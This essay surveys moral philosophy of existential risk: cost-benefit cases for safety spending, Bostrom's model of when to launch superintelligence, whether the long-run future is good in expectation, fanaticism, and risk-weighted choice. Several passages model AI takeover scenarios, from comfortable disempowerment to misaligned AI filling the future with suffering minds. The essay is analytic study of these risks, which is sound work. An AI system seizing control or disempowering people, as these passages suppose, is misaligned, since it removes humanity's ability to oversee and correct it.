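Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of future generations, because doing so would demand too much of people alive today. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in existential risk would justify huge sacrifices. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would not put up with this for long.

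Their own case uses the standard method for judging safety regulations in the United States. They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control efforts and research on AI safety. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
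3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if people born later don't count.

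The second step is the weakest, since nobody can measure how much the package would reduce the risk. But there is some room for error. Counting only living Americans, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1.

They also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations enormous weight. Many of the best measures would be the same under both policies, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point. Halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

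For AI, the overlap depends on how humanity would lose control. Research that stops AI systems from seizing power would prevent both lethal and bloodless takeovers, so fear of death is enough to justify funding it. Preventing a gradual loss of influence in which nobody dies would need another justification, such as people's dislike of being ruled, which also counts under this method. Suppose Americans think comfortable disempowerment is 1% as bad as their own deaths. With the same value per life and the same discounting, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $12 billion to them. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the AI part of their package would cost up to $10 billion. A modest preference for self-government might therefore justify that part by itself, if the spending reduced the risk by that much.

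### A case for taking the gamble

If we count only existing people, we may also have reason to accept large risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age and disease, and he thinks such an AI could find ways to prevent most of these deaths. He compares launching it to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

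In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how long people would live with superintelligence. If they would gain only 20 years, and so live another 60, the threshold falls to 33%.

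Waiting could make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore adds an annual death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and lets the risk of catastrophe shrink at a steady rate r. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

At that point, another year of safety work would save about as much expected life as another year of ordinary deaths would take. The table applies the rule to an initial risk of 50%.

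| Fall in the risk each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. In more detailed versions of his analysis, Bostrom assumes that extra years of life become less valuable as people get more of them, which makes waiting more attractive. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He tentatively advises developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

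The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 5% a year, then under the rule, someone with ten years left should accept a 66% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 23%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

These models include the risk that AI kills people, but losing control does not count as a loss in itself. Bostrom remarks that even a 100% chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable, since it might not kill everyone. For example, if a takeover were certain, killed half of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 more years each, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 700. If the survivors lived only as long as they would have anyway, it would fall to 20.

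Counting future generations gives a very different answer. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes the usual reasoning, which treats the harm of delay to people alive today as negligible compared with the risk of extinction or radical disempowerment. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay at the present rate. On the total view, if A is the future at stake and each death counts as one lost life, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 160,000.

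The same rule shows why people who care only about themselves would accept more risk than humanity should. For humanity, the danger of waiting is that something else causes extinction in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and becomes negligible after a successful launch, then under the rule humanity should wait about 64 years for an initial risk of 50% to fall to 2%. Binder (2021) similarly found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

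### What people alive today want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that people alive today care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He cares about future generations, and thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a very long life in exchange for a large chance that everyone dies. He also criticises the paper for ignoring consent. Nobody could opt out of such a risk the way a heart patient can refuse an operation, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes it.

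In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who had written about gradual disempowerment, made a similar point. He said that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he does not endorse all things considered. He also thought this view was at least as close to how governments behave as the total view is, because they spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out after everyone alive has had a happy life.

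Surveys support this distinction. Shulman and Thornley report one in which people compared human extinction with near-extinction, much as Parfit had asked his readers to do, and only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people evidently care whether humanity has a future, but how much they care depends on what they have just been thinking about.

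Concern for humanity's future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction in Bostrom's simplest model by an amount that depends on how strong the concern is. If people value humanity's continued existence as much as 40 extra years of their own lives, the acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 94%. To lower it to 10%, they would have to value humanity's existence as much as 12,200 years of their own lives. That number is so high partly because, in the model, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. If people thought the longer life was only three times as good, the acceptable risk would be 67% without any concern for humanity's future, and 50% if they valued that future as much as their own 40 years.

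The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a few powerful people could keep control of AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did all the work better, though this would not stop someone who enjoyed dominating others. Very long lives would make servitude much worse. If 1,400 years of servitude are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the gamble is worthwhile in the simplest model only if the good outcome is at least three percentage points more likely than servitude. With a 45% chance of each and a 10% chance that everyone dies, people would be better off keeping their 40 years than taking the gamble.

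## Whether the future is good on balance

The worked examples have given a human-led future a positive value, usually 39 points on a scale where extinction is 0. If its expected value were negative, extinction would be an improvement by this measure. An essay from the research group Sentience Institute points out that the usual case for preventing extinction assumes that human survival and expansion into space would be very good in expectation. A future with far more people could also contain far more misery, though many people take the assumption for granted.

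### What future people will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, defend the assumption on the total view and similar views. They begin by imagining that today's world spreads into space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but for every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and at least 100 million insects and spiders. In their model, the total value of such a future is positive if animals count in proportion to their number of neurons, but negative if they count in proportion to the square root of that number.

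How we weight animals against humans makes a large difference. Suppose a human has a million times as many neurons as a small animal, and there are 100,000 of these animals for every human. The animals together matter a tenth as much as the human if we weight each by its number of neurons, but 100 times as much if we use the square root of that number. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that we can't tell whether the future will be good by projecting the present forward.

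Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what future people will want. Future people's aims could be similar to what you would value after long reflection, unrelated to it, or exactly opposite. Exactly opposite aims seem unlikely, because there are so many other things to want and far more people wish others well than wish them harm. People with powerful technology would therefore probably devote more resources to creating happiness than to creating misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this makes the expected value of settling space positive on most views that add up welfare, though not on those that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

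The case for expecting a good future is weakest on harm that nobody intends. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. Future projects might similarly use huge numbers of sentient digital workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of resources go to making minds as happy as possible, and each percent adds 100 points. Another 0.1% goes to making minds as miserable as possible, at −100 points per percent. Together these are worth 990 points. If the other 89.9% of resources go to projects whose workers suffer, the future is bad on balance once that suffering subtracts more than about 11 points per percent.

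Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this danger, but think that even slight concern for such workers could prevent most of it. Digital minds also needn't share our capacity for pain. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that within minutes an animal can lose all its chances of having descendants but can't gain nearly as much, which may be why agony is easier to produce than ecstasy. A designed mind would not have that history, which removes one reason to expect it to suffer. We still don't know what digital minds' lives would be like if nobody cared about them.

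Avoiding extinction would let our descendants stay at home if they discovered that settling space would do more harm than good, but rulers who would fill space with suffering are also the least likely to hold back because of it. In one calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the future a 90% chance of being worth between −0.9 and 0.9, and found that the option of not settling space added only 0.07. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some effort should go towards preventing the worst futures in advance, and says that this is not a reason to make extinction more likely.

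### The harm humans do to other animals

Greaves cites the philosophers David Benatar (2015) and Todd May (2018) for the view that humanity's early extinction would be good on balance because of the harm we do to other species. This follows only if the harm outweighs the value of human lives and continues for much of the future.

Factory farming is the clearest evidence for the first part. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. They expect the practice to decline as substitutes for meat get cheaper and people care more about animals, though meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. Factory farming would have little effect on the future's total value if it lasted one more century out of a thousand, but it could have a large effect if people took it to other planets.

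Our effect on wild animals is harder to judge. So far, humans have mainly reduced their numbers by destroying habitats. This is a harm if wild animals usually have good lives, but many may not. A cod can produce a million young, and nearly all of them die before they can breed. If these short lives contain more pain than pleasure, human extinction would probably increase suffering in the wild, because the habitats would grow back. Humans are also the only species that might one day improve wild animals' lives. Anyone who argues for human extinction on grounds of animal welfare therefore needs a view about whether life in the wild is good, as well as evidence of human cruelty.

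### Suffering that happiness can't make up for

Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this conclusion from two claims that many people find plausible:

- There is some number of lives of unrelieved torture that is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Adding happy lives makes the world worse if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

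Suppose we add a trillion happy people to the world. By the second claim, adding some number of slightly bad lives along with them would make the world worse overall. By the first claim, enough tortured lives would be worse than those slightly bad lives. So adding the happy people together with that many tortured lives would also make the world worse, and the same argument works for any number of happy people.

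Mogensen shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tortured life, given some structural assumptions, such as that we can compare any two populations. If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000.

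This conclusion seems to make extinction desirable. If ten trillion people will live in the future, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a tortured life, we should expect 10,000 such lives. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and he considers this implication its greatest drawback. He adds that the suffering in question might be so extreme that nobody will ever experience it. We might also have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is better.

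Rejecting either claim avoids the conclusion. On the total view, the first is false. If a tortured life is worth −100 and a slightly bad one −0.001, then more than a quadrillion slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. This follows from putting all lives on one scale and adding up their values, though many people find it hard to believe.

Rejecting the second claim means that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. This might be true if autonomy or a meaningful life matters in a different way from small pleasures and discomforts. Rejecting the claim would also affect the argument about animals. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10,000 trillion ants, but if their lives are only slightly bad, they could not outweigh the best human lives.

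Someone who uses the expected-value measure would more naturally reject the first claim. The measure assigns a number to each outcome, and no ordinary number can represent suffering that outweighs every possible amount of happiness. A more moderate view, which counts suffering more heavily than happiness, avoids this problem. Suppose the future worth 39 consists of 45 points of happiness and 6 points of suffering. Counting the suffering double reduces the future's value to 33, and the value becomes negative only if suffering counts more than 7.5 times as much as happiness.

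The most extreme view is negative utilitarianism, on which we should minimise pain and give happiness no weight. Gustafsson (2022) argues against it in *Against negative utilitarianism*. He accepts that many familiar counterexamples to the view have equivalents that count against classical utilitarianism, so he looks for counterexamples that have no such equivalents. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that his counterexamples have equivalents too, and that the equivalents are worse.

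According to Knutsson (2017), the most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that anyone who could destroy the world would have a duty to do so. He observes that people who make this objection often accept traditional utilitarianism. But the total view has a similar problem, since it ranks a future in which AI successors kill everyone and create 100 trillion good lives above one in which humans flourish. The objection therefore seems to count against always producing the best outcome by any means at least as much as against giving priority to suffering.

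### A limit on good but not on bad

The expected value of the future could also be negative if there is a limit on how good the world can be but none on how bad it can be. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue as follows:

1. If goodness has a low upper limit, Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, is already close to it. Call that limit 1.
2. A solar system whose resources all went to producing agony would be at least as bad as Common-sense utopia is good, so it is worth −1 or less.
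3. Badness has no limit, and we could reach about 10²² star systems. If all of them were like this, the future would be worth −10²² or less.
4. If the chance of that future is greater than one in 10²², it lowers expected value by more than 1, which is more than all the good futures together can add.

One in 10²² is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row, so it would be very hard to justify confidence that the probability is lower. Even a lower probability wouldn't be enough, because smaller hells matter too. A one-in-a-thousand chance of agony around 1,000 stars also lowers expected value by 1. The total is positive only if the expected number of star systems in agony is less than one.

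We could instead say that badness has a limit too. MacAskill and Assadi test this by imagining a solar system full of people in agony, and a technology that will either end their civilisation painlessly or make the number of sufferers ten times as large. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger population is below 10%. (The paper states this condition the wrong way round.) But if badness is close to a limit, the larger population might be only 1% worse. We should then accept a 98% chance of multiplying the suffering by ten in return for a 2% chance of ending it, which most people would find reckless.

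Rejecting the low limit on goodness seems better. If happiness around 10²² stars is 10²² times as good as happiness around one, the best futures can balance the worst. The result then depends on which are more likely, and MacAskill and Assadi expect far fewer people to try to maximise the bad than the good. (Someone could also refuse to multiply such tiny probabilities by such huge values, but that means rejecting expected value as the rule.)

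MacAskill and Assadi argue against using a low upper limit on value to defend Maxipok, since such a limit could imply that survival is bad in expectation. They aren't recommending extinction. Their argument is also a problem for the claim that comfortable disempowerment would be nearly as good as the best possible future, because that claim relies on the same limit.

### What happens to the definition

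Greaves's inequality uses the loss from extinction as its benchmark, so it relies on her assumption that extinction would be enormously bad. Suppose instead that the future has an expected value of −10 and extinction is worth 0. With a threshold of 50%, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. Any event with a loss greater than −5 then qualifies, including events that raise expected value by less than 5 points.

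| Event | Expected value afterwards | Points lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Life gets slightly better | −6 | −4 | Yes |
| Life gets much better | −4 | −6 | No |
| Suffering spreads | −100 | 90 | Yes |
| Painless extinction | 0 | −10 | No |

The definition still includes the spread of suffering, but it also includes a modest improvement.

The share of expected value lost is informative only if the good futures clearly outweigh the bad ones, so it becomes unreliable even before the baseline turns negative. If there is a 50.5% chance of a future worth 100 and a 49.5% chance of one worth −100, the expected value is 1. An event that shifts half a percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one lowers this to 0, which by the definition makes it as bad as extinction.

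Greaves leaves open what the benchmark should be if extinction isn't very bad, because the answer probably depends on why it isn't. If the reason is harm to animals, she suggests using only the value of human lives. For example, human lives might be worth 50 points and the harm to animals −60. If a dictatorship reduces the value of human lives to 5 and leaves the harm unchanged, the loss is 45 points, or 90% of the benchmark. This answer is sensible, but the approach wouldn't help someone who thinks human lives themselves contain more suffering than happiness.

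Another possible benchmark is the gap between extinction and a very good feasible future. If extinction is worth 0 and that future is worth 100, an event that lowers expected value from −10 to −70 loses 60% of the benchmark, and an event that changes nothing loses none. People would still have to agree on which futures are feasible. Someone who thinks no feasible future is better than extinction would need a different scale, perhaps from extinction down to a very bad future.

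### Losing more than everything

If the future's expected value is positive, an event that leads to something worse than extinction removes more than 100% of that value. Disempowerment can do this because civilisation continues, so there can be many more lives that are terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that misaligned AI might create large numbers of digital minds to work for it and not care how they felt. Humans would have no power to intervene.

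Suppose the baseline is 39 and AI systems take permanent control, with a 90% chance of comfortable disempowerment, worth 2, and a 10% chance of a future full of suffering, worth −60. The expected value after the takeover is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−60) = −4.2. The takeover removes 43.2 points, or about 111% of the baseline, so it is worse than extinction even though it would most likely leave everyone comfortable.

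Because comfortable disempowerment is worth so little here, the takeover is worse than extinction if the chance of the terrible future is above about 3%. If the alternative were a future worth 10, the threshold would be about 14%. Even AI systems that were indifferent rather than cruel could bring about the terrible future if they had a use for minds that suffer.

An AI takeover that killed every human could also remove more than 100% of the future's expected value if the AI systems went on to create suffering on this scale. This is why Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even pessimists about humanity should probably want to prevent extinction by misaligned AI. Someone who expects a value of −5 from a human-led future and −50 from one run by AI would prefer an empty universe to either, but would still have a strong reason to keep humans in control.

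## Whether expected value is the right way to weigh risk

The argument that a one-in-10²² chance of agony could make the whole future bad in expectation relies on multiplying values by probabilities. The case for treating disempowerment as nearly as bad as extinction does too, so both depend on whether that is a sensible way to judge a risk.

### What the theorems prove

Expected value owes much of its standing to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered a person choosing between lotteries, and assumed that this person's preferences meet four conditions:

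- They can compare any two lotteries.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If B comes between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which one they prefer.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, its utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility.

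The theorem doesn't require utility to rise in proportion to an outcome's value. For example, someone might choose between a secure, comfortable future without human control, worth 30, and a gamble under human control with equal chances of a future worth 100 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50. But a person whose utility is the square root of value assigns the secure future a utility of about 5.5 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. They choose the secure future and still meet all four conditions.

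Expected value theory therefore needs the further claim that an outcome with twice the value has twice the utility. Some philosophers make this true by definition because, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, they take "how much better" to get its meaning from how we weigh risks. But on that definition, a galaxy with twice as many happy people need not be twice as good, so we can no longer work out how much is at stake from estimates of how many people could exist.

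A more practical argument is that the rule works well over time, because the average result of a bet repeated many times will almost certainly be close to its expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that we live only once and make too few decisions to wait for rare wins. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so the results can still average out. That is a good reply for charities choosing among health projects, but it is much weaker for extinction or a permanent takeover, because a civilisation that loses such a bet can't place it again.

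### Tiny chances of enormous goods

If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value leads to fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a good to a certain large good whenever the uncertain good is big enough. A gamble with any probability p of winning, however small, has a higher expected value than a sure good worth v if the prize is worth more than v/p.

The classic example is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is:

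**½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …**

The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected payout, so a person who maximises expected value should give up any finite sum to play, even though only one game in 1,024 pays more than 1,024.

Wilkinson gives a modern case, *Dyson's Wager*. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly use it to save somebody from malaria. The other researches how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future, and your gift has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours giving to the positronium charity, even if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

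Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999, so each one looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

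Their general argument, which calls fanaticism "recklessness", goes as follows:

1. Start with any certain good.
2. Assume that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight enough fall in its probability.
3. Keep making such trades until the probability is as small as you like. Each gamble is better than the one before.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the last gamble is better than the certain good.

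To avoid fanaticism, we have to reject either transitivity (step 4) or the assumption in step 2. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that reject step 2 "timid". A theory that sets an upper limit on value is timid, because a prize close to the limit can hardly get any better.

Timid theories can also recommend strange bets on remote possibilities, although people adopt these theories to avoid such bets. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, people live in a utopia, and their historians are almost sure that the past was just as good. According to a few conspiracy theories, an earlier generation forged the records to hide a horrible past. One policy will help everyone alive if the records are true, and another will help a few people only if the conspiracy theories are true. If the records are true, the world's value is already so close to the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing.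 A timid theory can therefore favour the second policy.

Another case starts with a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We replace it with one that has the same chance of running and saves 10,000 lives when it does, except in the 1% of runs where a fault reduces this to 999. That seems clearly better. We then repeat the change, each time saving ten times as many lives in a normal run and one fewer in a faulty run. After 1,000 changes, a faulty run saves nobody, so the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If every change was an improvement, the extra lives saved make up for the fall in probability from 10% to 9.9%, which may be inconsistent with a timid theory.

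Fanaticism also has odd results. A fanatic prefers a St Petersburg game to any finite prize, but every such game ends with a finite prize. After playing one, they would therefore always swap their winnings for a new game, even though the two games were equally good before either began. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem affects every fanatical theory, including those that don't use expected value.

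Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. He gives little weight to our intuitions about small probabilities, since studies have found that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that is wrong 1 time in 100 as on evidence that is wrong 1 time in a million. He concedes that somebody could refuse one of the devil's trades. His stronger arguments concern events we can't affect. An opponent of fanaticism may have to rank two charities differently depending on how well life went in ancient Egypt. They may also have to leave two options unranked even though they know how they would rank them if they learned more. Other philosophers have criticised the argument about Egypt, and Wilkinson defends its premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

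*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three principles. Roughly, these are that rankings don't go in a circle, that we shouldn't favour an option that turns out worse whatever happens, and that for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. Someone who believes in a best possible world can reject the third principle, but then faces the problems of a limit on value.

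Being unsure which moral theory is right may not prevent fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who weighs moral theories by expected utility, and who prefers one option to another whenever no theory ranks it lower and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem by John Harsanyi implies that this person's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory's utility has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even slight confidence in a fanatical theory makes the person a fanatic. They add that we could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

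### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some people would rather use expected value for ordinary risks and ignore extremely unlikely outcomes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton defends a modern version.

Ignoring every outcome with a tiny probability doesn't work, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is also a tiny chance of each of the many ways those years could go. If we ignored all of those, the chance of ten happy years would be worth nothing. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends of the ranking, except to break ties.

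This still requires a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. A 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize is also still better than any certain good, and hardly anyone who dislikes fanaticism will find this much more acceptable.

One defence of ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so we should let them treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should then apply to probabilities just above the threshold. If we may ignore a probability of ε because it is close to zero, we may ignore 2ε because it is close to ε, and so on, until we may ignore every probability.

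Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also causes problems when people act together. Suppose 10,000 donors each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million, and the threshold is one in a million. Under this rule, each donor should ignore the effect of their own gift, even though together the gifts lower the risk by one in a thousand. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that discounting very small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

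### Whether disempowerment is a long shot

*Dyson's Wager* is a poor comparison for an AI takeover if the takeover is fairly likely. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%, and nobody proposes ignoring a probability that high. Tiny probabilities are mostly a problem for individuals, whose donation or career might change the chance of a takeover by only one in a billion. Governments that could lower the risk from 10% to 9% would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a takeover.

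Much of the expected value lost in a takeover might come from a tiny chance of an enormously valuable future. In earlier examples, the future had an expected value of 39 under human control and perhaps 10 under AI successors. If there were also a one-in-a-billion chance that humans, but not the successors, would create a future worth a trillion, the expected value under human control would rise by 1,000, and so would the loss from a takeover.

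| | Baseline | Value after a takeover | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the one-in-a-billion chance | 1,039 | 10 | 99% |
| Ignoring it | 39 | 10 | 74% |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe in both cases if the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value. If the threshold is 90%, it counts as one only because of a future that almost certainly wouldn't have happened even without the takeover. A critic of fanaticism can therefore take the danger seriously but reject the largest claims about the stakes.

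The concern about relying on tiny probabilities matters more if we think the enormous futures are very unlikely. Nearly all the future lives in Newberry's estimate depend on space settlement or digital minds. Counting the lives that depend on digital minds means relying on a tiny probability if we think such minds are nearly impossible, but not if we give them a 20% chance.

### Preferring a secure future

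People can also be cautious when no probability is tiny. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she will certainly see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, so the expected value is 50. Pettigrew thinks she can reasonably choose the 49. We can't explain this choice by saying that extra birds matter less to her.

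The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows such choices. We start with the worst outcome an option could have. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p² instead. For the choice between security and the gamble under human control, this gives:

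- Secure, comfortable disempowerment: 30
- Even gamble between 100 and 0: 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25

The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 to 30, but the secure option scores higher under the cautious rule, 30 to 25. If human control were such a gamble, losing it in exchange for the secure option would remove 40% of the future's expected value, yet a person who used the cautious rule would welcome the change.

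The rule also makes a large difference to the earlier worked example, in which human control meant a 30% chance of a future worth 100, a 30% chance of one worth 30 and a 40% chance of nothing. Human control had an expected value of 39, but its risk-weighted value is 0.6² × 30 + 0.3² × 70 = 17.1. AI successors certain to create a future worth 15 would therefore remove 62% of the expected value but only 12% of the risk-weighted value.

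However, nobody can be certain what AI successors would do. If the expected value of 15 comes from a 15% chance of 100 and an 85% chance of 0, its risk-weighted value is only 0.15² × 100 = 2.25, and the loss is 87%. A risk-averse weighting therefore favours the more predictable future, which is unlikely to be a takeover by AI systems with unknown goals.

Buchak's rule doesn't prevent fanaticism. Squaring a one-in-a-million chance reduces its weight to one in a trillion, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough prize can still outweigh any certain good.

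### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew argues that caution might require longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future, to favour extinction. He compares a charity that makes extinction less likely with one that works for a painless end to humanity. A donation to either changes the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000. Value is measured in years of extremely happy life, and the last column applies the squared rule to his figures.

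| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

By expected value, the long happy future counts 100 times as much as the miserable one, and a donation to prevent extinction adds about a billion happy years. With the squared rule, the miserable future counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so under this rule it makes things worse overall, and the charity that works to bring about human extinction ranks highest. Pettigrew gets the same ranking for any exponent above 1.5, which he considers only moderately cautious.

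Pettigrew thinks this may apply even to people who aren't cautious themselves. In one example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue before she can consult the others. She knows that five would accept the risk of serious injury and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because choices that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He doesn't recommend hastening extinction, though. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value or consequentialist ethics, but he remains neutral himself.

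*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be, so we can't simply take their attitudes to risk as given. It adds that even very cautious people might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face later than to avoid them by ending humanity. Pettigrew's own figures support this. A donation to the charity for a painless end lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. If anyone knew how to make a donation cut that chance by 1% of its current value, the reduction would be 1,000 times as large.

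The result also depends on how likely the happy future is. Under the squared rule, if a miserable future is 100 times less likely than a happy one, preventing extinction makes things worse only when the happy future has a probability below about 1%. If the happy future has a 30% chance, it gets a weight of 9%, and the miserable future gets 0.6%.

Pettigrew suggests that the long miserable future might be one in which an oligarchy has enslaved everyone else. The caution behind his conclusion is therefore also a strong reason to prevent the cruellest forms of disempowerment.

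### An economic model of the gamble

Economists often represent caution by assuming that extra consumption matters less as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this to work out how much risk a benevolent planner should accept from AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans. They consider four outcomes:

- Nobody builds such AI, and the economy grows by about 1.75% a year.
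- Somebody builds it but humans keep control, and growth is somewhat faster.
- AI takes over and keeps serving human interests, and growth reaches perhaps 30% a year.
- AI takes over with harmful goals, or its goals become harmful later. This is "doom", which includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

The probability of doom is:

**p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

Here p₁ is the chance that the AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that good goals later go wrong. With invented values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 30%, the chance of doom is about 20%.

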